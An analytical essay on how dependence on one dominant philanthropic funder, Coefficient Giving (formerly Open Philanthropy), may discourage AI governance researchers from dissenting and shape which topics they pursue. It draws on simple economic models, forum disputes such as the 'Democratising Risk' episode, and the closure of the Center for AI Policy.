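Disagreeing with a grantmaker can hurt a researcher's chances of funding even when the grantmaker is fair-minded, as an example with invented numbers shows. Half of all analysts are careful and reach the right conclusion 90% of the time, while the other half are careless and right half the time. The grantmaker is 80% sure that licensing would work and can judge analysts only by their conclusions. If an analyst reports that licensing wouldn't work, the grantmaker's estimate of the chance that the analyst is careful falls from 50% to 34%. If the analyst reports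 that it would work, the estimate rises to 60%. The grantmaker has reasoned correctly in both cases, but analysts learn that endorsing licensing helps them get a grant.

If the grantmaker had been undecided about licensing, neither report would have changed the analyst's standing. The penalty comes from the grantmaker's confidence, and it shrinks if the grantmaker can judge the quality of the reasoning directly. It also depends on analysts knowing what the grantmaker thinks, which is likely in a field where both attend the same events. A two-year grant for general support works something like the flat pay in Prendergast's model, since no single report affects it, but the pressure returns as the renewal gets close.

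### The decision to publish

Suppose a researcher has written a critical paper and is deciding whether to publish it. The present job is worth 100 to the researcher, counting pay, interest and standing, the outside option is worth 70, and publishing is worth 10. If p is the chance that publishing leads to losing the job, the expected loss is 30 × p, so the researcher publishes if p is below 10/30, or about 33%.

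| Researcher's situation | Cost of losing the job | Publishes if the feared chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| Outside option worth 70 | 30 | 33% |
| Outside option worth 20 | 80 | 12.5% |
| Outside option worth 95 | 5 | always publishes |
| Outside option 70, and a 0.6 chance that another funder would rehire | 12 | 83% |
| The same, with a 0.2 chance of rehiring | 24 | 42% |
| Outside option 70, after a raise that makes the job worth 120 | 50 | 20% |

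A second funder changes the decision a lot, even if the researcher hasn't taken any money from it. With a 0.6 chance of an equally good job, the fallback is worth 88 (60% of 100 plus 40% of 70), so losing the present job leaves the researcher only 12 worse off. This protection depends on the second funder being independent. If it treats the first funder's displeasure as a bad sign, the chance of rehiring might drop to 0.2, and most of the protection would disappear.

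The raise in the last row creates a less obvious problem. A funder that pays better than anyone else gives researchers more to lose, which makes them more careful about what they publish. Caldwell and colleagues model ordinary work in a similar way, with employers paying more than workers could get elsewhere so that workers will put in more effort to keep their jobs. A generous philanthropy could keep researchers silent by the same mechanism, even if it didn't intend to.

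The researcher's decision depends on how likely they think punishment is, not on how likely it actually is. If a funder would punish one critic in fifty but researchers believe it would punish two in five, the researcher in the first row keeps quiet. If the funder is vindictive but the researcher doesn't know it, the researcher publishes and is punished. To get more criticism, a funder has to convince researchers that punishment is less likely, and tolerating critics does this only if other researchers hear about it.

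Researchers may also fear reactions from people other than the funder. Suppose a researcher with an outside option of 20 sees a 5% chance that the funder would react badly and an independent 10% chance that their own director would. The chance that at least one of them reacts badly is 14.5%, which exceeds the 12.5% limit and stops the paper, although neither risk alone would have done so. Colleagues' jobs may depend on the same grant, and concern for them could make the researcher more cautious still.

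The value of 10 is only what the paper is worth to its author. If the paper would correct a mistake in a whole field's policy, it might be worth far more to everyone else, but the author will weigh that benefit only as far as they care about it. Too few such papers will therefore appear, even if every researcher judges the risk correctly.

### Does the theory fit a philanthropy?

Coefficient could have the power to underpay researchers even if not making a profit left it with no reason to use that power. Goolsbee and Syverson point out that their evidence of colleges' power doesn't require colleges to maximize profit, and that only the further claim that colleges exploit it would. But a funder that wants to do the most good per dollar does have some reason to economize on salaries, because the savings could pay for more research.

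The prediction of low pay is the weakest one for this field, because think tanks set the salaries and have to compete for staff with each other and with AI companies. High salaries in AI governance wouldn't show that researchers feel free to disagree, however, and could mean the opposite, by the arithmetic in the last row of the table.

A better objection is that Coefficient created many of these jobs. In the standard model, a dominant employer hires fewer people than a competitive market would, which leaves workers worse off. Without Coefficient, AI governance research might be a much smaller field rather than a competitive market, and many of its current researchers would be doing work they like less, so the standard complaint that monopsony destroys jobs doesn't apply here.

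The argument about dissent still applies, because a researcher deciding whether to publish compares 100 with 70 regardless of who created the job. A funder that creates a job much better than the alternatives also creates that gap. Researchers can therefore have good reason to be grateful to a funder and also fear losing its support.

A funder that wants criticism can also pay for it. If a prize raised the value of the paper from 10 to 30, the researcher in the first row would publish unless the danger seemed certain. But if the funder's own staff choose the winners, the yes-men problem comes back, because researchers have a reason to write criticism that the staff already half accept. Outside judges would avoid part of this problem.

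Goodwill among a foundation's current staff helps researchers only while those staff are in charge, and a foundation can change its managers. Caldwell and colleagues describe research by Acemoglu and others which found that after companies brought in managers with business degrees, wages fell, more workers quit and profits rose, while productivity stayed the same. Caldwell and colleagues read this as a sign that the companies already had the power to lower wages, and that the earlier managers' sense of fairness had kept them from using it.

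The theory makes a fairly strong prediction about the topics newcomers choose but a weak one for established researchers, who are costly to move to new topics and more likely to have other support. Its strongest prediction is about dissent, because that prediction requires only that researchers' current job be better than their next best option and that they have some fear of losing it. The theory also implies that most open critics of the funder will have something to fall back on, such as tenure, savings or a standing offer from elsewhere. Finding this pattern wouldn't prove the theory, because people with tenure and savings are usually older and better known, and their criticism gets more attention anyway.

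## What does it cost a researcher to disagree with the funder?

Disagreeing with a dominant funder could hurt a researcher in three ways. The funder could refuse a grant because of what the researcher has said. An employer could block the researcher's paper, or get rid of the researcher, to protect its own grant. Colleagues could give an unenthusiastic reference when a grantmaker or another employer asks about the researcher. The researcher could avoid all three by saying nothing, but then the argument would go unmade.

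Published accounts contain reasonable evidence that researchers have kept quiet about their disagreements and faced pressure from senior colleagues. None seems to establish that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has refused a grant to punish someone for disagreeing. It may never have done so, but such a refusal would also leave much less evidence than a quarrel with a colleague.

| Route | Who acts | What would document it |
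|---|---|---|
| Refused grant | Grantmaker or donor | Internal records, or critics losing grants that similar applicants keep |
| Employer protecting its grant | Director or senior colleague | Messages or testimony about a blocked paper |
| Informal reference | Anyone a grantmaker or employer consults | Testimony from someone who gave or heard the reference |
| Silence | The researcher | Surveys, abandoned drafts, private remarks |

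### A paper that senior scholars tried to stop

The best-documented case concerns a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). *Democratising Risk* criticized how researchers study existential risk, the risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose its chance of a good future. Their field overlapped with early AI governance, and Dafoe had also done his governance work at FHI.

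Cremer and Kemp criticized what they called the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs. The first is that humans becoming something beyond human has value (transhumanism). The second is that we should maximize total well-being, counting everyone who could ever exist (total utilitarianism). The third is that we should often choose whatever is best for the very distant future (strong longtermism).

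Cremer and Kemp argued that few people hold all these beliefs, so a field that builds them into its definitions may misjudge which risks matter and recommend dangerous remedies. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition, for example, it is an existential catastrophe if humanity never reaches technological maturity. A fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major new technology would count as a worst-case outcome, alongside extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately from the question of what future is best, to borrow from mainstream risk assessment, and to give the public more say over policy.

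The paper also reported in a footnote that Open Philanthropy had granted more than $14 million to FHI and $196 million for work on risks from AI. It observed that the techno-utopian worldview "appears to resonate with key funders" and cited the writings of Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, as an example. Cremer was therefore criticizing the ideas of someone who ran a major funder of Cremer's own institute.

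*Democratising Risk* came out in late December 2021, in its 28th version. More than 20 people had reviewed it, around half of whom the pair had picked as likely sceptics. They described the process in a forum post of the same name. Many reviewers challenged its arguments and improved the paper, while others accused the pair of poor scholarship or bad intentions.

Some reviewers told Cremer and her co-author that the field was already diverse and welcomed criticism. According to the post, the same people then tried to stop the paper's publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. They were often senior scholars, who said privately that any critique of central figures in EA would rule out funding from EA sources such as Open Philanthropy. In her later essay, *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer recalled that some of them thought the institutions where she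 and her co-author worked "might vanish".

The post doesn't name these scholars or quote their messages, which Cremer said was to protect their privacy. So readers can't tell how many scholars there were, or whether they gave nervous advice or made threats.

Several funders replied under the post. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the EA movement, apologized for what the two had gone through. Although the paper lists his book among the techno-utopian texts, he offered to fund in-depth criticism of EA and longtermism and invited anyone interested to email him. Another grantmaker wrote that the criticisms "wouldn't count as a black mark" in any of their funding decisions. A third was glad the paper was out and said that whoever had warned the authors "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, also offered to pay for critiques.

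Aaron Gertler, who disclosed that he was about to start a job at Open Philanthropy, gave the most detailed case that the scholars' worries were unfounded. FHI had dozens of researchers and a steady flow of grants, and he found it inconceivable that a single paper would end those grants. Open Philanthropy had also funded dozens of other AI organizations, whose staff must have written plenty that it disagreed with. CSER didn't appear in Open Philanthropy's grant database, so it had no grant to lose. Gertler had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism for three years and heard many private conversations among leaders and funders. He had looked for a documented case of retaliation but never found one.

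His argument about FHI is persuasive, but his argument about CSER isn't. Researchers at an institute without a grant may still hope for one, and a funder can punish the institute by never making the first grant. Gertler's failed search is also better evidence against open retaliation than against hidden retaliation, because a grantmaker who held a grudge could describe the next application as weak.

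Cremer mostly agreed with Gertler about the funder. She and Kemp had asked the senior scholars why they expected Open Philanthropy to react so badly and had found none of their reasons convincing. Cremer's own dealings with its staff suggested the opposite. But the scholars had influence over the funding and jobs of more junior researchers, and they had acted on their fear, justified or not. Cremer thought Open Philanthropy might be behaving well while people lower down did harm by assuming it wouldn't, and she asked how anyone could prevent that.

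Émile P. Torres, a fierce public critic of longtermism, had originally been a co-author, a fact disclosed later. After rereading the discussion, one commenter thought this could explain why some reviewers saw the paper as a hostile attack, since they might have known of Torres's accusations against prominent longtermists. Another commenter said threats to funding were just as bad with Torres on the paper. Someone else replied that if the authors had concealed a co-author, readers should trust their summary of a long series of private conversations less. That seems fair, but the central claim doesn't rest only on the authors' word. The funders who replied under the post treated the warnings as real but mistaken, rather than disputing that anyone had given them.

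Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* came out again under the same title in September 2024, as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*. The forum post doesn't report that anyone lost a grant over the paper. It lists the losses as "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors", and losing collaborators and mentors could matter as much to a junior researcher as losing a grant.

Cremer was a named critic at an institute that depended partly on the funder's money, which makes this one of the more informative cases. But the post drew over 300 comments and several public promises from funders, so retaliating would have embarrassed them. A researcher who criticizes a funder in a little-read working paper has no such protection.

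### Refused grants

Luke Muehlhauser set out Open Philanthropy's position in *lukeprog's Quick takes* in late 2024. He wrote that it was fine and normal for grantees to disagree with the funder, even substantially. He said Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed "in a major way" with the premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including some who doubted that AI poses such a risk at all. He added that its grantees disagreed with one another and sometimes advocated nearly opposite policies.

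This rules out a blanket policy of refusing dissenters, but it doesn't show that they have the same chance as everyone else. Suppose 1,000 people who agree with the funder apply for grants and 400 succeed, while 1,000 equally good applicants who disagree also apply and 200 succeed. The funder could point to 200 dissenting grantees even though disagreement had halved an applicant's chances. Only the funder has the records of refusals needed to compare success rates, and even those wouldn't show who had decided not to apply.

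People can also disagree with a funder about different things. A grantee who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe disputes an idea. One who argues that the funder picks its grantees badly disputes the competence of the people reading the application, who may find that harder to forgive. Muehlhauser also supplied examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticizing leading AI companies, but these show only that its grantees can attack somebody else. (Two of the examples were mistakes, because the writers worked for a publication that Open Philanthropy hadn't funded.)

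Sceptics about AI risk have had mixed experiences. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post described "massive social pressure" within EA to take the risk of extinction seriously. Another, who also leaned towards scepticism, hadn't felt much censored but complained that people had largely ignored the arguments. Most researchers know the disappointment of being ignored, which can happen without a funder's involvement.

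Researchers who think they were denied funding because of something they said may be mistaken. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy turns down the vast majority of the opportunities it sees, for many reasons, and that most of the guesses he had come across about why it turned down particular ones were wrong.

Even a well-meaning grantmaker may find it hard to tell bad work from unwelcome work. One commenter under *Democratising Risk* called the paper poorly argued because it covered too much and skipped obvious counterarguments. The commenter didn't think this justified cutting anyone's funding, but thought researchers who consistently argue badly should eventually lose theirs. Others replied that judgments of quality are hard to separate from disagreement with the conclusions. Cremer had noticed that the only reviewers who called the paper unrigorous were EAs who had reacted to it emotionally.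 Funders have to refuse weak work, but a grantmaker who sincerely finds a hostile paper weak may be reacting partly to its hostility.

Oliver Habryka accepted that Open Philanthropy was willing to work with its harsh critics, but thought its main donor was less tolerant. His "honest best guess" was that public criticism of Good Ventures or Dustin Moskovitz could very much affect whether Open Philanthropy got a grant approved. He thought criticism of Open Philanthropy itself would also reduce the chance of Good Ventures funding, but by much less. Muehlhauser's replies in that exchange addressed Habryka's other points but not this one.

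Habryka's suggestion is plausible because the donors have the final say. Open Philanthropy has acknowledged that as Moskovitz and Cari Tuna became more involved, some decisions its staff would once have made alone began to reflect the couple's input. It also said that the couple still deferred to staff to an appropriate degree. A grantmaker's promise not to hold criticism against an applicant is evidence of the grantmaker's own intentions, but it can't bind the donors.

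Habryka expanded on this in a podcast interview posted in May 2025 (TimothyTelleenLawton, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*). He said that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this had severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. He added that a good project with little reputational risk might still fail if the low risk wasn't obvious (*Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, another post of the interview).

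If this is accurate, a critic could lose funding even if no one minded the criticism, because a researcher who gets into public fights, with the funder or anyone else, looks like a riskier grantee. Concern for reputation may also make whole subjects unfundable, which affects what people choose to work on. But Habryka was guessing about criticism, and he named no critic whom Good Ventures had turned down for it. He is also not neutral, since he thinks Open Philanthropy's overall effect on the world has been bad.

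### Employers who protect their grants

Senior colleagues have good reason to be more cautious than either the author or the funder. Suppose an institute's director thinks a paper has a 2% chance of ending a grant that pays 30 people. The expected loss is 0.6 jobs. For an author who considers just their own job, it is 0.02. The director may therefore try to stop a paper that the author is willing to publish, even if they agree about how the funder is likely to react.

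The pressure on Cremer and Kemp is probably an example of what researchers face when they disagree with a funder. The people who applied it worried about institutions and donations, and some had influence over junior researchers' positions, but the post doesn't claim that the funder knew about it. It is unclear whether they managed Cremer and Kemp. Cremer wanted to keep attention off FHI and CSER and attributed the problem to individuals with standing in the EA community.

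A director can also ask the funder what it would think of a planned action. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy held an online question-and-answer session for job applicants, *AMA* (Coefficient Giving, Cotra and colleagues, 2023). A commenter claimed that the funder sometimes used its influence to press organizations not to disrupt the status quo, but gave no example. Trevor Levin, who had joined its AI governance team that June, disagreed in a personal capacity. He wrote that people, including some without grants, often ask the staff about an action they are considering, and that the staff will tell them if it might be counterproductive.

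Levin denied that this amounts to defending the status quo. He pointed to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which he considered disruptive and useful. Open Philanthropy staff had been excited about it and spent time finding more signatories before publication. He also said that senior staff listen to junior colleagues and sometimes change their minds. Another recent recruit agreed, and wrote that Muehlhauser had repeatedly shown that he valued people disagreeing with him.

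These accounts are convincing about life inside the funder, but a grantee's position is different. A program officer who calls a planned report counterproductive may only be offering an opinion, but a director who has to renew a grant with that officer next year may treat it as an instruction. Both could truthfully describe the conversation, the officer as advice and the director as pressure. However tactful the officer is, the opinion has more force than it would coming from an outsider.

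*Doing EA Better* (2023), a long critique of the movement by an anonymous group, hints at other cases. It repeats hearsay that people faced "(soft) censorship" from their superiors for criticizing prominent EAs' ideas in depth, but gives no names or details.

A manager may also attribute their own objection to the funder. One commenter on the Cremer and Kemp case imagined a director who thinks a new researcher's paper is bad but, to avoid making an enemy, warns instead that it will endanger the funding. The commenter had no evidence that this had happened, and others objected angrily to the implied accusation. Still, the general possibility deserves some weight, because "The funder won't like it" is easier to tell a colleague than "I don't think this is good". A researcher who hears it will come away with an exaggerated fear of the funder.

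### References from people who know each other

An AI safety researcher who had turned down a part-time grantmaking job wrote in a forum discussion that grantmakers had sometimes asked for the researcher's opinion of grant applicants. The researcher thought many grants depend at least partly on such social judgments, which will favor friends of friends. In Berkeley, where much of the AI safety community lives, grantmakers and grantees often work in the same offices and go to the same parties.

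Funders make better decisions when they ask for references, but a reference can hurt an applicant's chances even when the referee has nothing against them. A referee might describe a colleague as talented but quarrelsome, and a grantmaker with several good applicants might then choose one who sounds easier to work with.

The same researcher had never suffered for speaking openly, but knew others who had, and suggested some reasons for the difference. The researcher held ethical views close to those of senior people, made careful claims in public, and saved vaguer complaints for trusted friends. Not being left-wing probably helped too, because the researcher thought some members of the community consciously regard leftists as bad for the quality of discussion. A left-wing commenter with a record of unpopular opinions replied that they had still reached the late stages of hiring at several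 EA organizations, though they suspected that others would count their forum comments against them.

*Doing EA Better* argued that funders are so closely connected that if an applicant admits heretical views to one, word will spread, and quite possibly none of the others will ever fund that person. It inferred this from how tightly the social network is clustered and didn't report a case of it happening.

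Another anonymous forum post claimed that close connections with Open Philanthropy's employees seemed almost necessary for getting money for technical alignment research, and noted that the well-funded groups it listed were all in the San Francisco Bay Area. Commenters replied that the list left out other organizations with large grants. One also suggested that people who care about AI safety move to Berkeley because their colleagues are there. If so, the move would explain both the grants and the friendships, and the overlap wouldn't show that friendship had won anyone a grant.

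References are the hardest of the four routes to document. A grantmaker who hears that an applicant is "difficult" may not know that the remark stems from a critical paper, and the applicant will never hear it. Cremer and Kemp reported losing mentors and collaborators, who would normally have recommended them, and this is about the closest published evidence.

### Silence, and what anonymous critics can show

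Ozzie Gooen, who evaluates EA projects and has done some funding work, wrote in 2023 that funders "still make me very nervous". He knew many of them personally, respected most, and blamed the situation more than the people. He saw only a few EA funders, whose opinions seemed highly correlated, and thought this might not change for decades. Upsetting one of them could therefore "feel like a lifetime ban" from almost any senior job in the movement.

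Gooen's account is valuable because he signed it and knew how funding decisions worked, so his nervousness can't have come from ignorance of the people involved. He also admitted he was afraid, which few people gain by doing. But his account is evidence only of fear, since he didn't say a funder had ever treated him badly.

He also asked whether honestly criticizing one's managers is worth a roughly 3% chance that they will resent it, even when they seem nice. In the model of the publication decision, a risk that small would rarely stop a paper its author cared about. But it could easily stop someone from making a remark in a meeting or a doubtful comment on a draft, because they would gain little from it. A funder could therefore receive the occasional long and angry critique but miss hundreds of small corrections.

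People who feel free to speak may underestimate how many others don't. A commenter on Gooen's post, a philosopher who had often criticized parts of EA and found it stressful, suggested that people who control funding hear plenty of disagreement from those who basically agree with them and conclude that everyone feels free to disagree. The commenter had spoken to many people who didn't find longtermism very plausible but had decided, rationally in the commenter's view, that it wasn't smart to say so. Cremer and Kemp reported that many EAs had privately thanked them for a paper those people wouldn't have dared to write. Some had agreed with its arguments but asked not to be named.

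By contrast, the academic who writes the blog *Ineffective Altruism* reported that effective altruists regularly invited him to speak because of his criticisms, read them to the end, and were more open than many of his other communities. He added that he had sometimes been frightened and couldn't promise that he would never be sanctioned.

*Doing EA Better*, published in January 2023, is the most ambitious anonymous account. It was more than 20,000 words long and had around ten contributors, most of whom worked on existential risk. It distinguished shallow critiques, which propose small technical adjustments in the movement's own language, from deep ones, which question its basic methods or its prominent figures. The contributors thought EA was very open to shallow critiques but remarkably resistant to deep ones.

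The group believed funders were sincere when they promised to tolerate criticism, but doubted they would keep the promise. Its members had noticed which projects got money, how similar the grantmakers' backgrounds and opinions were, and how close the main scholars were to the main donors. They concluded that for most people the only robust strategy was to "keep your mouth shut". The group said most of its members had insecure jobs that depended on grants or were living on savings while they applied for funding.

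The group defended this view in reply to a critic who commented on the post. It argued that he was a poor judge of whether EA is hostile to criticism because he was a well-known researcher with orthodox views, and that examples of deep critiques are few because fear keeps them from appearing. He replied that the group had no need to hide, and that publishing under a pseudonym and then citing the result as proof that people have to use pseudonyms was somewhat self-fulfilling. He answered the point about seniority with the example of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had criticized EA views on economic growth while very young and had been richly rewarded for it.

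The group's argument about missing examples is inconclusive, because deep critiques would be scarce if people were afraid to make them, but also if few people had any to make. Aschenbrenner's example doesn't settle the question either, since a paper about economic growth can disagree with EA opinion without threatening any funder. The better reply to the critic is that people with insecure jobs could reasonably refuse even a small risk, as the publication model predicts.

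Anonymous criticism has become common enough that EA Forum users have argued about the number of "burner" accounts, which people create for a single post or dispute and then abandon. These accounts show that some people think it is safer to hide their names, or at least find it more comfortable. The number of such people is unclear because one person can have several accounts. A moderator confirmed under *Democratising Risk* that the forum allows multiple accounts, and one user in a discussion of favoritism at Open Philanthropy acknowledged having had another burner account two years earlier.

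Readers also can't check whether an anonymous critic depends on the funder. The critic might be a junior researcher whose contract is about to end, a rejected applicant, or someone with a secure job who dislikes arguments. Anonymous criticism can't show whether the funder would have punished the critic, because the funder doesn't know who the critic is.

Anonymity can also harm other people. In the same discussion, an anonymous commenter who feared losing any chance of an EA job hinted that another user was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who had reviewed a draft of the paper. Ó hÉigeartaigh had to interrupt his leave to deny it and asked the moderators to check the accounts' addresses. The commenter, being anonymous, risked nothing by being wrong. Episodes like this give funders and directors a legitimate reason to discount anonymous complaints, including true ones.

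Researchers also keep quiet about funding in fields with more than one funder. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), based on long experience of writing research proposals and sitting on review panels, describes people complaining about the ordinary grant system in coffee breaks and after panel meetings, while in public "the fiction is maintained". Opting out can mean losing funding there too. So private complaints and public politeness among AI governance researchers don't by themselves show that a dominant funder has made things worse. Showing that would require evidence that they hold back more than researchers who can choose among several funders.

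No one seems to have surveyed AI governance researchers about disagreeing with their funders. Gooen ran a few quick Twitter polls on who felt uncomfortable criticizing whom, but called them "obviously very biased" because his own followers had answered. He recommended that organizations survey the people whose criticism they want, because people may feel unable to criticize even an organization that considers itself open to feedback. A useful survey of this field would be run by someone the funder doesn't pay, using a random sample from staff lists. That person would ask respondents whether they had dropped or softened a piece of work in the past year, and if so, whether they had been worried about the funder, their director or their colleagues.

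## How has dependence shaped what people chose to work on?

Funders have helped decide which AI governance projects survive, but few researchers have described changing their topic to please Coefficient Giving. Most published accounts come from people who did the work they believed in and then couldn't raise money for it, or who avoided a subject because of officials, employers or politicians.

### The Center for AI Policy

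The most detailed account is a series of posts that Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) in Washington, wrote in 2025 as the organization's money ran out. CAIP lobbied Congress for laws against catastrophic risks from AI. It was a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that can lobby much more freely than an ordinary charity but can't offer its donors a tax deduction. Its model bill would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block a system if its audit was unsatisfactory.

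Four volunteers without political experience launched CAIP in June 2023, and it had ten staff by January 2025. According to Green-Lowe, in under two years it held 406 meetings with congressional offices and got three of them to accept changes to draft bills, none of which passed.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had supported CAIP more than once, but Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic and the Long-Term Future Fund all turned it down, and it stopped operating in mid-2025. In its refusal letter, Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas and called its lobbying record better than expected, but still had "doubts about CAIP's political aptitudes". Open Philanthropy also had an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) groups, partly because few donors will fund them.

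Green-Lowe complained that he never learned what would count as success. He didn't know how many draft bills Open Philanthropy expected a group with $2 million to change, how many meetings it should have held, or whether these were the right things to count. He wrote that if he had known the donors' expectations in 2023, he might have turned the work down as impossible on that budget, or refocused it to meet those expectations.

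Green-Lowe's complaint about powerful funders is unusual because he wanted more guidance from them. He was willing to adapt CAIP's work to their expectations but didn't know what they were. The written scoring rules he recommended might have prevented wasted effort, but they would also have given donors more control over what CAIP did. CAIP did rewrite its bill in April 2025 to rely more on private auditors and less on officials, but it did so to appeal to Republicans.

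A former colleague of Green-Lowe's, who posted as T_W later that year, put more of the blame on CAIP itself. Several people had told T_W that CAIP hired too quickly, which left some staff in jobs that didn't suit them and the team short of technical expertise. Its members also disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two of the founding team left early. T_W started writing believing that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but came to think that most of them just set the bar too high. This change of mind makes the account more credible, because T_W had worked for CAIP and had reason to blame the funders. T_W's conclusion also fits Open Philanthropy's record, which includes recommending a large grant to another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation.

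The four refusals are weaker evidence that CAIP was weak if the funders relied on the same information. Green-Lowe thought they had given far too much weight to one early team member's loss of interest, which he said was mostly for private reasons. One of the SFF's advisers admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". Suppose each of four funders has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good group. All four would reject it less than 1% of the time if they judged it independently, but this could happen 30% of the time if they all asked the same person.

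Whatever CAIP's faults, its closure changed what the field worked on. T_W knew of no other advocacy group in 2025 drafting laws strong enough to reduce the risk substantially. CAIP's staff had to look for other jobs, although nobody had persuaded them that this work was a mistake.

Green-Lowe also described the experience of Soren Messner-Zidell, a senior director at the Brookings Institution with over 15 years in public advocacy. Messner-Zidell hoped to start an AI safety communications project, but after several weeks of negotiation, Open Philanthropy turned him down without a detailed explanation. The proposal may have been weak, or Open Philanthropy may have had better uses for the money. Without knowing the reasons, neither he nor anyone else who wants to do similar work can tell whether to improve the plan or give up on the subject.

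### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe saw CAIP's closure as part of a wider bias toward research. He estimated that AI governance in the United States had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

He made the estimate from organizations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. He counted people with titles such as "policy analyst" or "fellow" as researchers and those with titles such as "communications director" as advocates. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organizations did. He left out government employees, professors without a link to a policy group, and people working on technical safety or on recruiting others to the field.

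Some of these choices affect the ratio. Green-Lowe excluded CAIP's own ten staff because he expected them to leave the field. If he had counted them all as advocates, the ratio would have been 3.1. He also excluded 64 research positions at three British organizations, and including them would have raised the ratio to 4.8. Many researchers also do some advocacy. When he assumed that they spent a tenth of their time on it and were half as effective as a professional advocate, the ratio fell to about 2.8.

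Green-Lowe didn't publish his list of people, partly because some organizations prefer not to publicize their interest in catastrophic risk, but he offered to show it to readers with specific questions. The estimate is good enough to show that researchers clearly outnumber advocates. Later writers have repeated it without recounting, and T_W thought the true ratio was closer to five to one.

Green-Lowe compared researchers to surveyors on a building site. A crew of 1,000 benefits from a full-time surveyor, but two people building a house should both be putting up walls. He thought AI governance already had about a dozen good ideas that nobody was acting on, so more researchers would add little. This argument depends on those ideas being good. If nobody yet knows which law would help, a large lobbying effort could get the wrong one passed, and federal laws are hard to repeal.

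In late 2024, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, gave a similar reason for the funder's choices. He said most of his team's money had gone to developing talent and to basic research, rather than to advocacy for particular measures, because the team was so uncertain about the size of the risk and how to reduce it. The field's work is mostly research, which matches this preference.

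A funder's preference could produce this ratio even if nobody changed their plans. Suppose 100 people want to do research and 100 equally capable people want to do advocacy. If the funder supports 72 of the researchers and 20 of the advocates, the field will have 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Everyone with a job would be doing the work they had wanted to do, so a survey of them would show no sign of pressure.

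Green-Lowe suspected that grantmakers favored research because it was familiar. He counted about four people with academic backgrounds for every advocate on the major funders' AI safety teams. But grantmakers with research backgrounds may also have good reasons for preferring research, and it's impossible to tell from the count whether they favor it for those reasons or because it's familiar.

Tax rules would push money toward research even if the field had many independent funders. T_W pointed out that foundations and company matching programs often can't give to 501(c)(4) groups. T_W was 90% confident that between 1% and 15% of AI safety funding went to direct advocacy, and someone familiar with the field's funding told T_W their best guess was 2.5%. More than ten fellowships trained people for AI safety research, but T_W knew of none that led directly into advocacy.

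The ratio also covers the whole American field, whoever pays for it. A better test would compare organizations that depend mainly on Coefficient with similar ones that don't. If both groups had nearly four researchers for every advocate, Coefficient's preferences would be a poor explanation for the imbalance.

### Working with the political right

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several subjects that had together received less than 5% of its annual giving. It also decided not to fund others that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore, such as whether digital minds might deserve moral consideration. Dustin Moskovitz explained that money was less scarce than energy, attention and political influence, and hoped that other donors would fund these subjects.

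One of the limits directly affected AI governance. Muehlhauser had written that most people in the field were personally left of center, which made work with conservative audiences especially urgent, and that his team regularly recommended such work to "several funders". After a reader noticed that he hadn't said whether these included Good Ventures, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He added that the boundaries were fuzzy and might shift, and that the limit was much narrower than a refusal to fund anything even slightly right of center.

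Muehlhauser didn't think this should affect what people chose to do. Other donors had millions of dollars available for this work, perhaps tens of millions, but his team had searched for years and found only a few proposals good enough to recommend. Good Ventures also funded other work involving Republicans, including some by fellows from the Horizon program.

Oliver Habryka thought the limit created a "large negative incentive" for founders considering working with the political right. Muehlhauser had acknowledged that other donors decline most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, so a founder would be giving up the most dependable source of money for a much less certain one. Habryka also thought Open Philanthropy seldom met the people who could do this work well, partly because of earlier choices that it and Good Ventures had made.

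A shortage of proposals fits both views, since it could mean that few conservatives cared about catastrophic risks from AI or that those who did had heard the main donor wasn't interested. The timing slightly favors Muehlhauser, because his team had been searching for years and Habryka dated the change at Good Ventures to the previous year or two. But a field whose members mostly lean left could have put conservatives off before any donor set a formal limit. Neither Muehlhauser nor Habryka named a founder who had abandoned a plan because of the limit.

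Dependence may also have affected the grantmakers. Habryka expected Open Philanthropy to judge grants less accurately on subjects where its main donor had strong opinions, because staff who kept disagreeing with the donor would damage the relationship. In a separate discussion, Moskovitz accepted Habryka's impression that the donor's decisions had a chilling effect on Open Philanthropy's staff, and said this wasn't the aim.

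Good Ventures relaxed the limits in October 2025. Alexander Berger announced that it was open to recommendations on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work case by case. He didn't expect this to make much difference, because Open Philanthropy was by then working with more donors. A researcher who had left one of these subjects in 2024 might still hesitate to return, since Good Ventures had changed its policy in little more than a year.

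### Subjects avoided for other reasons

Jack Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He took this as a sign of how much their organizations depend on it. The question shows that staff think about the funder when they make plans, but Lewars didn't say which organizations were involved or whether any of them dropped a plan because of it. He works mainly with donors and global health groups, so the meetings may have had nothing to do with AI governance. Most organizations also consider what whoever provides most of their income will think of a new project.

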